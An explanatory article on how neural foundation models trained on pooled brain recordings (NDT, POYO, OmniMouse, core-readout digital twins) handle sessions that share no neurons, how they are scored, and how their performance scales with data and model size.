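# How neural activity models scale when trained across many recording sessions

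## Brain recordings, pretrained models and scaling curves

A neural foundation model is an artificial neural network that researchers train on brain recordings from many sessions at once and then adapt, with a little extra data, to a new animal, person or task. A session is one continuous recording from one animal or person. Most of these models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers traditionally fitted a separate model to each session, but since about 2021 a growing number of groups have pooled their recordings. These groups face a question that language model researchers had already faced, which is how much a model improves with more data or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A scaling curve plots a model's performance against the amount of data, model size or computation.

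The curves also interest people who hope to build human-like AI from brain data. In *Lo-fi approaches for uploading*, the neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut proposes low-fidelity emulation, which trains a model to reproduce a brain's activity and behaviour without copying its wiring, so that nobody has to record every neuron. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar idea, the "embodied digital twin", as a possible way to give AI systems the human capacities that lead to safe behaviour. Whether either idea is feasible depends on how much recording such a model would need.

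### What electrodes and microscopes record

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode in the brain picks up the voltage changes that nearby cells produce. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) pooled such recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys and people to train a model called NDT3. The hardware in those experiments sampled the voltage 30,000 times a second, and software filtered the signal and registered a spike whenever the voltage crossed a threshold the researcher had set. Spikes from several neurons near one electrode can cross the same threshold, so some laboratories sort the spikes by shape into "units", each presumed to be a single cell.

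Electrodes are therefore precise in time but record few cells. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the typical yield at hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Older arrays yield numbers at the bottom of that range. One 96-channel array in a macaque's motor cortex recorded between 171 and 413 units, according to *Selection of Essential Neural Activity Timesteps for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interface* (2021). Azabou, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding*, pooled 27,373 units from 158 sessions, an average of about 170 per session.

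Two-photon calcium imaging captures more neurons than the macaque recordings above, but with less precise timing. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers use mice whose neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium rises. They replace a small piece of skull with a window and scan a laser across the tissue below while a detector measures the brightness of each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues give a usual rate of 1 to 30 measurements a second and a maximum of about a million neurons in mouse cortex, roughly 1% of the mouse brain. The calcium signal is also slow, so a quick burst of spikes blurs into one bump, and software has to estimate the underlying spikes. The largest dataset of this type used for a single model is in *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), with 2.3 million neurons from 323 sessions in 73 mice, imaged 6 to 14 times a second. That averages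 about 7,000 neurons a session, about forty times as many as in the macaque recordings.

Both methods leave most of the brain unrecorded most of the time. Mineault and colleagues put the limit for one session at three to four hours with a Neuropixels probe, a widely used high-density electrode probe, that is not permanently implanted. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed, recordings are at least two to three orders of magnitude shorter than a lifetime. Recordings from people are made only in clinical settings and cover only tiny volumes of tissue.

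Two recording sessions seldom share neurons. Sessions from different animals cannot, and in mammals nobody can match a given cell in one brain to a corresponding cell in another. Within one animal, the recorded neurons change when experimenters move the microscope to a new patch or depth, or when electrodes shift slightly against the tissue. However, Willeke and colleagues note that the same cell may appear in several of their scans, and even twice in one scan when closely spaced imaging planes cut through the same cell body. Their figure of 2.3 million therefore counts recorded traces, and the number of distinct cells is lower.

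This means that a network's input 17 in one session is unrelated to its input 17 in the next. Ye and colleagues give a toy example with two noisy neurons, one that fires when the arm moves left and one that fires when it moves right. A model still needs data from this animal to determine which neuron is which, no matter how many hours of other animals' data it has trained on.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and three kinds of prediction

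Pooling sessions can teach a model what the sessions have in common. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes this common structure to collective patterns of activity among the neurons in a region. Different samples of cells from the same region can reveal much the same patterns, and the patterns look alike in different animals that perform the same movement. A model could learn the patterns from all the animals and then learn how the cells in each new session relate to them.

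Researchers first pretrain the network on the pooled recordings, then fine-tune it by continuing training on a small amount of data from the session or task of interest. Ye and colleagues let fine-tuning change every parameter of NDT3. In one of their tests, Willeke and colleagues froze the pretrained network and fitted only the parameters that describe the new neurons and animals. In either case, comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on the same small dataset shows how much the pooled data helped.

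The models differ in what they predict:

- **Encoding** is the prediction of neurons from a stimulus, for example the response of visual cortex to a film.
- **Forecasting** is the prediction of neurons from their own past. In the OmniMouse version, the model receives one second of activity and predicts the next.
- **Decoding** is the prediction of behaviour from neurons, such as running speed from visual cortex or the path of a hand from motor cortex.

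Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A decoder can do well while ignoring nearly everything in a recording except the few patterns that track the hand. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing foundation models do decoding or diagnosis, and that few could generate an animal's behaviour from moment to moment, as an emulation would have to.

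### How to score a prediction

Decoding studies mostly report R², the share of the variation in a signal that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always guesses the average scores 0. Worse guesses go below zero.

Many groups prefer to score predictions for single neurons by single-trial correlation, the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity on individual trials. Scores on this measure look poor. The winning entries on the main tracks of the Sensorium contests, public competitions to predict activity in mouse visual cortex, reached 0.33 in 2022 and 0.29 in 2023, according to Willeke and colleagues.

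These scores look poor largely because neurons are noisy. A typical cell responds differently each time a mouse sees the same film clip. If only 10% of the variance in a cell's activity repeats from one showing to the next, a model that predicted the repeatable part exactly would still miss the other 90%. Its correlation with any single trial would be the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32. A score of 0.3 is therefore close to the best any model could do for that cell from the film alone, but it is mediocre for a cell with half its variance repeatable, where the maximum is 0.71.

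FEVE, the fraction of explainable variance explained, corrects for this. Researchers show a stimulus repeatedly, estimate the noise from the differences between repeats, and remove it from both halves of the R² fraction:

FEVE = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

In the example, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.3 has a FEVE of about 0.9 for the noisy cell (0.09 out of 0.10) but 0.18 for the reliable one (0.09 out of 0.50). Mineault and colleagues therefore converted results from ten studies to FEVE to plot them on the same axes.

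FEVE counts all variation that doesn't repeat as noise, but some of that variation has causes that a model can detect, such as the animal's alertness, its running, or the activity of neighbouring cells. A model that receives other neurons' activity as input can therefore exceed the ceiling for predictions from the stimulus alone. For this reason, Willeke and colleagues leave their correlations uncorrected, which lets them compare encoding with forecasting on one scale. However, readers can't tell from a score of 0.3 how much room for improvement remains.

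### Scaling laws in language models

The idea that performance might follow a simple formula came to neuroscience from language modelling. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability, on average, to the actual next token. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computation. Each doubling of the parameters cut it by about 5%, as long as there was enough data. Returns diminished when either data or model size grew while the other was held fixed.

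They advised developers with ten times the computing budget to make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The industry followed this advice with models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one training length and one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink over time) for all their models. The loss partway through a long run is worse than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less data had looked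 less effective than it was. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Gopher to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the text. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

They summarised the runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

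L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for finite model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N or D grows, and A and B set their scale.

The constants need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fit was wrong: the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter as the best ratio. The corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually used and which the other two methods in the 2022 paper had supported all along.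 Their version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With an exponent of 0.366, halving the data penalty takes between six and seven times as much text.

Later work has found limits to the formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget, and that developers now deliberately train small models far past it because they cost less to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. Extrapolations from brain data deserve even less trust, because the curves are fitted to a handful of datasets rather than hundreds of controlled runs. For example, Willeke and colleagues had five dataset sizes in the largest such experiment in mice.

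### What a data-limited curve looks like

The formula separates the effect of too few parameters from the effect of too little data. With the corrected constants, Gopher's size penalty is about 0.05 and its data penalty is about 0.13. Making Gopher infinitely large and training it on the same text could have removed only the 0.05. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, and their sum is smaller than Gopher's.

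On a plot the same thing appears as a floor. Keep the data fixed and enlarge the model, and the loss falls until it flattens out at E + B/D^β. More data then lowers the floor itself. A model is data-limited when a larger version no longer helps but more data still does, so an experimenter has to vary both to find out. A plateau in model size alone proves little: the model may have reached E, the part that nothing could predict, or the training of the largest networks may simply have gone badly. (When the score is a correlation or R², the picture turns upside down, and the curves rise towards a ceiling.)

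Park and colleagues report in their survey that transformers for neuroscience tend to saturate with model size but not with data, which is the data-limited pattern. But "more data" is less clearly defined here than it is for text. A laboratory can add hours, cells, animals or new kinds of behaviour, and the formula represents all of these with a single D, although there is no reason to expect that doubling each would have the same effect.

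### Two meanings of "token"

Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on how they had cut text into tokens and so had no fundamental meaning. The problem is much worse with brain data because there is no agreed unit, and the designers of each transformer decide what chunk of activity counts as a token.

In NDT3 a token covers 32 electrode channels over 20 milliseconds and holds the number of spikes on each channel. An array with 100 channels produces four tokens every 20 milliseconds, the last of them mostly empty. Ye and colleagues count about 1 billion neural tokens in 1,750 hours of recording. The headline figure for OmniMouse is 150 billion, but there a token is one activity measurement from one neuron. (The chunks that enter the OmniMouse network are different again. Each adds a sixth of a second of one neuron's activity, which at the original imaging speed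 is one or two measurements.)

The ratio of 150 to 1 comes mostly from different ways of counting tokens. Under the OmniMouse rule of one value per channel per time step, NDT3's billion tokens become up to 32 billion, and the gap shrinks to about fivefold. OmniMouse's 150 billion measurements are spread over 2.3 million neurons, or about 65,000 each. At 6 to 14 measurements a second, that is about 1.3 to 3 hours per session, and very roughly 400 to 1,000 hours over all 323 sessions. The mouse dataset has more measurements because the microscope captured thousands of cells at a time, but it probably covers fewer hours than the motor-cortex recordings.

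## How one model learns from sessions that share no neurons

A transformer works on a list of tokens, each represented by a vector (a row of numbers of fixed length). Its basic operation, attention, mixes information between them. From each token the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

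Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that converts matches into weights. The formula works for any number of tokens, so one network can process a session with 50 neurons and another with 5,000. However, nothing in the formula tells neurons apart, so researchers have to build that information into the tokens, and their models differ mainly in how they do this. They also have to limit the number of tokens, because doubling it quadruples the number of comparisons.

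### A linear layer for each session

Joel Ye and Chethan Pandarinath's Neural Data Transformer (NDT), from 2021, uses one token per time step. The software divides the recording into short bins and counts each neuron's spikes in each bin, so a session with 100 neurons yields 100 counts per token. The network learns by masked reconstruction, in which the software hides the activity in randomly chosen bins and the network estimates it from the rest. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden activity serves as the training target.

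The network's output is an expected spike count r for each neuron in each hidden bin. Most of these models score it against the true count k with the Poisson loss, which comes from the standard formula for the probability of random, independent events:

loss = r − k ln r

(This omits a term that does not depend on the prediction.) Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second, or an average of 0.2 times per 20-millisecond bin. A prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.2 for an empty bin and 1.81 for a bin with one spike, for an average of about 0.52. A prediction of 0.02 lowers the loss for an empty bin to 0.02 but raises it to 3.93 for a bin with one spike, and the average rises to 0.80. The true rate always gives the lowest average. The loss also penalizes an error of a given size less in fast-firing neurons, whose counts vary more from bin to bin.

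NDT in this form cannot pool sessions. A list of 100 counts and a list of 140 do not fit the same network, and even lists of equal length would have different neurons in each position. The usual remedy is stitching, in which each session has its own matrix W with one column of D numbers per neuron, where D is the token length that the transformer accepts. Multiplying W by the list of counts x gives

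Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

so the token is the sum of the neurons' columns, each multiplied by that neuron's spike count. A second matrix converts the transformer's output back into N firing rates. Training adjusts these matrices along with the transformer, which all the sessions share.

The columns identify the neurons. In the earlier toy example of a left neuron and a right neuron, one session might list the left neuron first while another lists it second. If training gives the two left neurons similar columns, leftward movement produces nearly the same token in both sessions, so what the transformer learned from one session applies to the other.

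Stitching is useful even within one person, because the signals drift from day to day. The speech decoder in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* had a separate linear input layer for each day, followed by five recurrent layers shared across all days. When the team later switched to a transformer, they kept a separate input transformation for each day.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*, used a stitched NDT for recordings from several mouse brain regions at once. Their contribution, multi-task masking (MtM), changes what the software hides. Hiding whole time bins trains a network to interpolate in time, but gives it no practice at predicting one neuron from another at the same moment. MtM picks one of four patterns at random for each batch of data:

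- **Causal masking** hides later time steps, and the network predicts them from earlier ones.
- **Neuron masking** hides random neurons, and the rest of the population serves as the evidence.
- **Intra-region masking** hides some neurons in one brain region and allows only the other neurons in that region as evidence.
- **Inter-region masking** hides neurons in one region and allows only neurons in other regions.

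A learned "prompt" token at the front of the list indicates which masking pattern is in use. At test time the researchers supply the prompt that suits the task. Training on varied masks matters because a network trained on intra-region masks alone failed at the other three kinds of prediction. The training objective remains the Poisson loss on hidden activity. To decode behaviour, Zhang and colleagues fit a linear model to the firing rates the network outputs.

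### Patches of electrode channels

Stitching needs a column for every neuron, which is a problem when data are scarce. Ye, Collinger and colleagues point out in *Neural Data Transformer 2* (2023) that it can add thousands of parameters to a model when a clinical dataset has only a few dozen trials, which raises the risk of overfitting. Earlier projects reduced this risk by starting the stitchers from sensible values, which they could calculate because every session repeated the same stereotyped movements. Monkeys reaching freely for random targets don't repeat their movements this way, and stitching performed poorly on those data.

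Their alternative, NDT2, has no parameters for individual neurons. It groups neighbouring recording channels into patches, and each token holds the spike counts of one patch in one 20-millisecond step. Memory limited the model to about 2,000 tokens. Since 2.5 seconds of recording contain 125 steps, that left 16 tokens per step. With the usual 100 to 200 electrodes, the researchers therefore put 16 to 32 channels in each patch. If the channels do not divide evenly, the software pads the last patch with blanks.

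The same weights convert every patch into a token, whichever session it came from. NDT2 then adds context tokens, learned vectors for the session, the subject and the task. These specialise the network with few extra parameters, but only crudely, because a single vector has to represent everything peculiar to a session.

Pretraining is again masked reconstruction with a Poisson loss, and half the patches are hidden. A six-layer encoder processes only the visible patches, which saves memory, and a smaller decoder estimates the hidden ones from the encoder's output. The encoder had about 3 million parameters in most experiments. To predict movement, the researchers attach a second small decoder and train it on recorded velocities.

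In NDT3, Ye and colleagues kept the patches but replaced masking with next-token prediction, the objective of models such as GPT. They turn each recording into one continuous stream and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The stream includes behaviour, with one token per dimension at each time step. A 100-channel array produces four neural tokens per step and two-dimensional reaching adds two behaviour tokens, so each two-second NDT3 sequence contains 600 tokens.

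In some sessions with people who have brain implants, the recorded cursor movement came from an earlier decoder, which may have been poor, or from a program that the person only watched. NDT3 therefore uses two extra tokens during pretraining. One marks whether brain activity was driving the movement, and the other reflects how successful the control was.

NDT3 uses cross-entropy instead of the Poisson loss for spike counts. It treats each count (0, 1, 2 and so on) as a separate category and assigns it a probability. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the true count. For behaviour, the loss is the squared error. Within each time step, the neural tokens come before the behaviour tokens, so the network can decode movement as it happens. During evaluation, the researchers blank out past behaviour and omit the two extra tokens. Otherwise the network could score well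 by extending the hand's previous path and ignoring the neurons.

NDT3 needs no new parameters for a new task, but it depends heavily on the order of the channels. Within one implant, channel 17 is the same electrode every day, even if the neurons near it change, so a patch keeps roughly the same meaning. Between implants, the order is arbitrary. Ye and colleagues simulated this by shifting the channels of one session by half a patch. After the shift, a monkey's own earlier sessions were no more useful than another monkey's. Spike-sorted neurons have no natural order either. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues, who had to use patches of 128 neurons to keep training computationally manageable, did better with stitching than with NDT2's patches.

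### One token per spike

*A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* introduced POYO, a model that takes individual spikes as input instead of binned counts. Each spike is a token with two parts, a time stamp and a learned vector of 128 numbers for the unit that fired. The vectors are stored in a lookup table with one row per unit, so all of a unit's spikes share a vector and differ only in their timing. The number of units can therefore change from session to session without any change to the network.

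A unit that stays silent would not appear in such a list, although silence can be informative. The torch_brain software library's code for POYO+, a successor model, therefore also creates a start token and an end token for each unit.

POYO encodes time by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on its time stamp. The match between a query and a key then depends on the interval between their time stamps, so two spikes five milliseconds apart have the same temporal relation wherever they fall in the one-second window.

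Using one token per spike produces fewer tokens than using one per neuron per time bin when neurons fire rarely. In *BrainWideBench*, a benchmark built on recordings from 139 mice, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) counted tokens both ways for the same 2.17 hours of data. One token per spike gave 66 to 82 million tokens, while one token per neuron per 20-millisecond bin gave 584 million. The spike sequences are still long. If 170 units each fire ten times a second, one second contains 1,700 spikes, and full attention between them would take about 2.9 million comparisons in every layer.

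POYO avoids this by compressing the spikes into 512 latent tokens, which are learned vectors spread evenly over the window. In a single cross-attention step, the latent tokens supply the queries and the spikes supply the keys and values. This step takes 512 × 1,700, or about 870,000, comparisons. Later layers process only the latent tokens, so each needs about 262,000 comparisons regardless of the number of spikes. One version, trained on 100 sessions, had 24 layers.

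A second cross-attention step produces the output. Researchers supply an output query for each moment at which they want a prediction. The query contains the time and a learned vector for the session, which helps the model account for differences in equipment and set-up. Because queries can fall at any time, the same model can train on movement data sampled 100 times a second in one laboratory and 1,000 times a second in another. A small network then converts the result for each query into, for example, horizontal and vertical hand velocity.

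POYO is trained by supervised decoding, so the error in its predicted movement drives every adjustment, including those to the unit vectors. A recording without measured behaviour therefore cannot be used for training. The unit vectors also capture only what helps to decode the measured behaviour, so they do not fully describe how a neuron responds.

*Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions* (Azabou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced POYO+, which extends the design to calcium imaging and to many tasks at once. Calcium responses vary in amplitude as well as timing, so each token also encodes amplitude. The output query also includes a learned vector for the task, and each task has its own final layer. Training minimises a weighted sum of cross-entropy, for tasks such as identifying which stimulus was on the screen, and squared error, for quantities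 such as running speed. Azabou and colleagues found that the network's internal representations separated brain regions and cell types, although they had not given it either label.

### Per-neuron tokens and 119 masks

OmniMouse uses the same kind of tokens and compression step as POYO+, but it predicts neural activity as well as behaviour. Willeke and colleagues feed it two seconds of data at a time, resampled to 30 values a second. A small filter slides along each neuron's 60 values, covering ten at a time and moving forward by five, producing 11 tokens per neuron. The software draws 4,096 neurons from a session, which makes about 45,000 tokens. Cross-attention compresses these into at most 4,096 latent tokens.

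Each neural token also includes an identity vector, the sum of three learned vectors for the neuron, the session and the animal. A vision transformer turns the film the mouse is watching into tokens, which the main stack of layers combines with the latent tokens. The five behavioural traces (running speed and four pupil measurements) each have one token for the whole two seconds.

The decoder predicts a neuron's hidden activity by using that neuron's identity vector and a time stamp as the query. The same vector also labels the neuron in the input. All neurons share the network's last layer, so anything that distinguishes one neuron's responses from another's must be in the identity vector.

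The 119 masks determine what the network receives on any given training step. They vary how many neurons are visible, for how long, how much of the film is visible, and whether behaviour is an input or a target. Some of the combinations match familiar tasks:

- With the film and the behaviour visible and all neurons hidden, the task is encoding.
- With only earlier neural activity visible, the task is forecasting. A gap of five samples before the target prevents the resampling from leaking the answer.
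- With the activity of all 4,096 neurons visible and the behaviour hidden, the task is decoding.
- With 64, 256 or 1,024 neurons visible throughout, the network predicts the remaining neurons from their neighbours, which Willeke and colleagues call population prediction.

Most of the others are mixtures, such as a film that stops partway through the target second. When neurons are the target, the network predicts the last second of activity for up to 3,072 of them. The loss is the Poisson loss for neurons plus one tenth of the squared error for behaviour, which brings the two terms to a similar size. Unlike MtM, OmniMouse has no prompt token for the task, because the visible inputs and the output queries already define it.

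### A shared core with a readout for each neuron

Vision researchers had been pooling neurons for years before these transformers, with a design that avoids the input problem altogether. A core-readout model receives the stimulus and predicts the neurons, so the neurons appear only at the output. The core is a large network that converts a film into a stack of feature maps, each of which shows where in the image a particular pattern occurs. The readout is a small set of weights for each neuron. In simplified form,

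rᵢ(t) = f( Σ_c wᵢ_c · h_c(xᵢ, yᵢ, t) )

where rᵢ is the predicted response of neuron i, h_c is feature map c, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the place in the image to which the neuron responds, wᵢ_c is the weight it gives to that feature, and f keeps the result positive. Two neurons that respond to the same kind of edge in different parts of the screen can share their weights and differ only in position. Every neuron in every animal contributes to the training of the core, because an error in any prediction changes the features that all the readouts use.

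In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues built "digital twins" of mouse visual cortex this way. A digital twin is a model of one animal's recorded neurons that researchers can test on films the animal never watched. The model has two additional modules before the readout. The perspective module uses eye position to determine which part of the screen the mouse was looking at, and the modulation module accounts for running and pupil size, which reflect how alert the animal is. The core is recurrent, so it carries information forward from earlier frames.

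The basic design cannot forecast from neural activity because it does not take neural activity as input. Willeke and colleagues compared OmniMouse with an extended version of the basic design by Finn Schmidt and others. This version adds an encoder that estimates a hidden brain state from the activity of some neurons and uses that estimate to predict the rest.

### What neuron identities cost

Stitching columns, unit vectors and readout weights are all lists of numbers fitted to individual neurons. Each list represents one neuron's role in a form that a network shared by all neurons can use. The lists are short, but a large dataset needs a great many of them.

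In the main text of the OmniMouse paper, each neuron's vector has 128 numbers. For 2.3 million neurons that comes to

2,300,000 × 128 = 294 million parameters

which is about two and a half times the 115 million shared parameters in the "80-million-parameter" model. The true figure is probably higher. The paper's own tables of settings give 256 numbers per neuron, which would make 589 million, and list 779 million parameters for neurons, sessions and animals together. The 396 vectors for sessions and animals account for only about 100,000 of these, so the total fits about 3 million neuron vectors better than 2.3 million. Whichever count is right, most of the model consists of neuron identities:

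| Model name | Main transformer layers | All shared parameters | Identity parameters | Sum | Identity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMouse-1M | 1.7M | 6M | 779M | 785M | 99% |
| OmniMouse-5M | 5.1M | 10.4M | 779M | 789M | 99% |
| OmniMouse-20M | 19.1M | 29.1M | 779M | 808M | 96% |
| OmniMouse-80M | 88M | 115M | 779M | 894M | 87% |
| OmniMouse-300M | 308M | 348M | 779M | 1,127M | 69% |

(The sums are recalculated from the other columns. The printed totals for the two smallest models are about 100 million higher than their parts.)

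The names refer roughly to the size of the main transformer layers. The largest model is about 180 times the size of the smallest by that measure, 58 times counting all the shared parameters, and only 1.4 times counting every parameter. A claim that performance stops improving with "model size" therefore applies to the shared network and not to the length of the identity vectors, which Willeke and colleagues kept the same. They also leave the neuron-specific parameters out of the computation they plot, which is reasonable. Kaplan and colleagues likewise excluded the vectors for individual words when they counted the parameters of language models.

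A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so more text gives it more examples of the same words, but a new recording session brings new neurons. Each needs its own vector because no one can tell in advance which earlier neuron it resembles. Even a previously recorded cell gets a second vector if it appears in another session. At 128 numbers per neuron, a typical mouse imaging session of 7,000 neurons adds about 0.9 million parameters, and the roughly 100 million neurons of a whole mouse brain would need nearly 13 billion. Willeke and colleagues list this linear growth as a limitation of their model because it makes training expensive and may prevent the use of larger datasets.

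This growth in parameters also complicates the scaling formula from language models, which treats parameters and data as separate quantities. Adding sessions increases both, while recording the same neurons for longer adds only data. Longer recordings improve the estimate of each identity vector. Additional sessions help the shared network, but each brings new vectors that the model must learn from that session alone.

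Identity parameters take less computation to train than their number suggests. Each batch comes from one session and includes 4,096 neurons, so it uses only about a million of the 779 million identity parameters. Willeke and colleagues took advantage of this by dividing the sessions among their processors. Each processor stores the vectors for its own sessions, so only the shared weights have to stay synchronised.

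The number of per-neuron parameters varies greatly between designs. POYO learns 128 numbers for each of its 27,373 units, which takes about 3.5 million parameters. NDT2 and NDT3 have no per-neuron parameters, but they are sensitive to how the channels are arranged.

### What a new animal requires

All of these designs can take in an animal that was absent from pretraining, but they differ in how much has to change:

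| Design | What the new animal adds | What the researchers train |
|---|---|---|
| Stitched NDT, MtM | Input and output matrices, session vector | The pretrained model with its new parts, by further masked reconstruction on the new session |
| NDT2 | Context vectors | The whole network, first on neural activity and then on behaviour |
| NDT3 | Nothing | The whole network, with the pretraining objectives |
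| POYO | Unit vectors, session vector | Only the new vectors |
| OmniMouse | Neuron, session and animal vectors | Only the neuron and animal vectors, in a test on five mice |
| Core-readout | A readout for each neuron | The new digital twin, with the shared core frozen |

POYO adapts to new neurons through a procedure called unit identification, which adds blank rows to the lookup table, freezes the rest of the network, and adjusts the new rows until the decoded movement matches the recorded movement. In effect, this places each new neuron among the kinds of neuron that the network already handles. *NeuroLens* (2026) used the same procedure to adapt POYO to unseen days of recording, but also trained a new final layer for the behaviour.

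Freezing the network leaves so few parameters to fit that a short recording may be enough. It also gives a cleaner test of pretraining, because everything except the new vectors was learned from the earlier animals. But a frozen network can only recombine what it has already learned. If the new animal performs an unfamiliar task, or the electrodes sit in an unfamiliar region, there may be no identity vectors that work well. Retraining the whole network allows for such differences but risks overfitting to the small new dataset.

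The training objective determines what a new recording must contain. POYO needs behaviour alongside the spikes. A stitched NDT can adapt from neural activity alone, which is easier to obtain than behaviour when the person is paralysed. A core-readout model needs neural activity recorded while the animal watches films.

Some networks can describe a neuron they have never encountered without further training. Andre and colleagues tested two, NuCLR and NEMO, which compute a neuron's vector directly from its recorded signals instead of looking it up in a table, as POYO and OmniMouse do. On mice not used in training, a neuron's brain region could be predicted far better from these vectors than from the fitted vectors of the decoding and forecasting models. But identifying a region is much easier than decoding a movement or predicting the next second of activity. The pretrained models that Andre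 and colleagues tested on those tasks still needed calibration on each new animal. For this, the benchmark's decoding tests supplied an average of about 270 one-second training windows per session.

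## Controlled scaling experiments in mouse visual cortex

Measuring how extra data affects a model requires changing the amount of data while keeping the network, the test animals and the scoring the same. Two large studies have done this with recordings from mouse visual cortex. Wang and colleagues trained one shared core and then varied how many minutes of recording each new mouse supplied. For OmniMouse, Willeke and colleagues varied the number of recording sessions in the training data and the size of the network. The studies are not independent, because they share several researchers and OmniMouse was trained partly on recordings from the earlier project.

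### A core trained on eight mice

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched films with their heads held still above a treadmill. They trained the shared core on data from eight of the mice, which covered more than 900 minutes of film and about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core and fitted only the readouts and the small modules for eye position and behaviour to each of four new mice. As a control, they trained the same network from scratch on each new mouse alone. They trained both versions on seven amounts of film, from 4 to 76 minutes, for a total of 56 models. They had chosen the network's design and training settings on a separate group of mice, so neither could have been tuned to the test animals.

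Wang and colleagues score their model with a normalised correlation. They average a neuron's responses over repeated showings of a film, correlate that average with the model's prediction, and divide by the highest correlation that the remaining noise allows. If only 10% of a neuron's variance is repeatable, a perfect model's correlation would be 0.32 on single showings and about 0.73 on the average of ten, and dividing by 0.73 gives a score of 1. These scores therefore run much higher than single-trial correlations for predictions of the same quality, so a 0.65 from Wang and colleagues can't be compared directly with a 0.35 from OmniMouse.

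On new natural films, the models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of data to pass a median score of 0.65 in all four mice. The models with the pretrained core needed less than 30 minutes. The difference was larger for drifting Gabor patches, which are blurred striped patterns. The pretrained models passed a median of 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural film, while the models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

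The core also helped with short recordings. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. The team had to fit 14 scans into as short a period as possible, and the scans averaged 42 minutes of training data each. Median scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained from scratch on single scans, and from 0.58 to 0.76 for models that used the core.

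These savings apply only to data from the new mouse. The pretrained models used far more data in total than the models they outperformed, because their core was trained on 900 minutes of recordings. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a new recording is expensive or, as with MICrONS, impossible to repeat. But the core was always trained on the same eight mice, so the experiment cannot show how much better a core trained on 80 mice would be.

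Wang and colleagues' network was 25 to 46% more accurate than the previous best model even when both were trained on exactly the same data. That gain must have come from the network's design and training, although Wang and colleagues describe their larger training dataset as the main reason their models outperform earlier ones. They also added attention to the core's recurrent layers. The modified network did about as well as the original with the full data, but worse with 4 minutes of film. They suggest that the original design may suit scarce data better, or that the modified one may have needed more tuning.

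### Unfamiliar stimuli and anatomy

The tests included five kinds of stimulus that the models had never trained on: the Gabor patches, still photographs, flashing dots, drifting noise, and clouds of dots that moved in a common direction. On all five, models with the pretrained core were more accurate than models trained from scratch.

The researchers also tested whether experiments on the model could replace experiments on the mouse. For about 30,000 neurons in three mice, they measured each cell's preferred orientation in both the living animal and its digital twin. The two estimates differed by a median of 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, and by 7 degrees when a looser criterion included 43% of the neurons. They didn't report a comparable figure for the weakly tuned majority, whose preferred orientation is harder to define.

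Each neuron has 512 readout weights, which specify how strongly it responds to each feature the core extracts. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict anatomical properties from these weights in the MICrONS mouse. It identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 cell types defined by shape, accuracy was 32%, compared with 9% for guessing.

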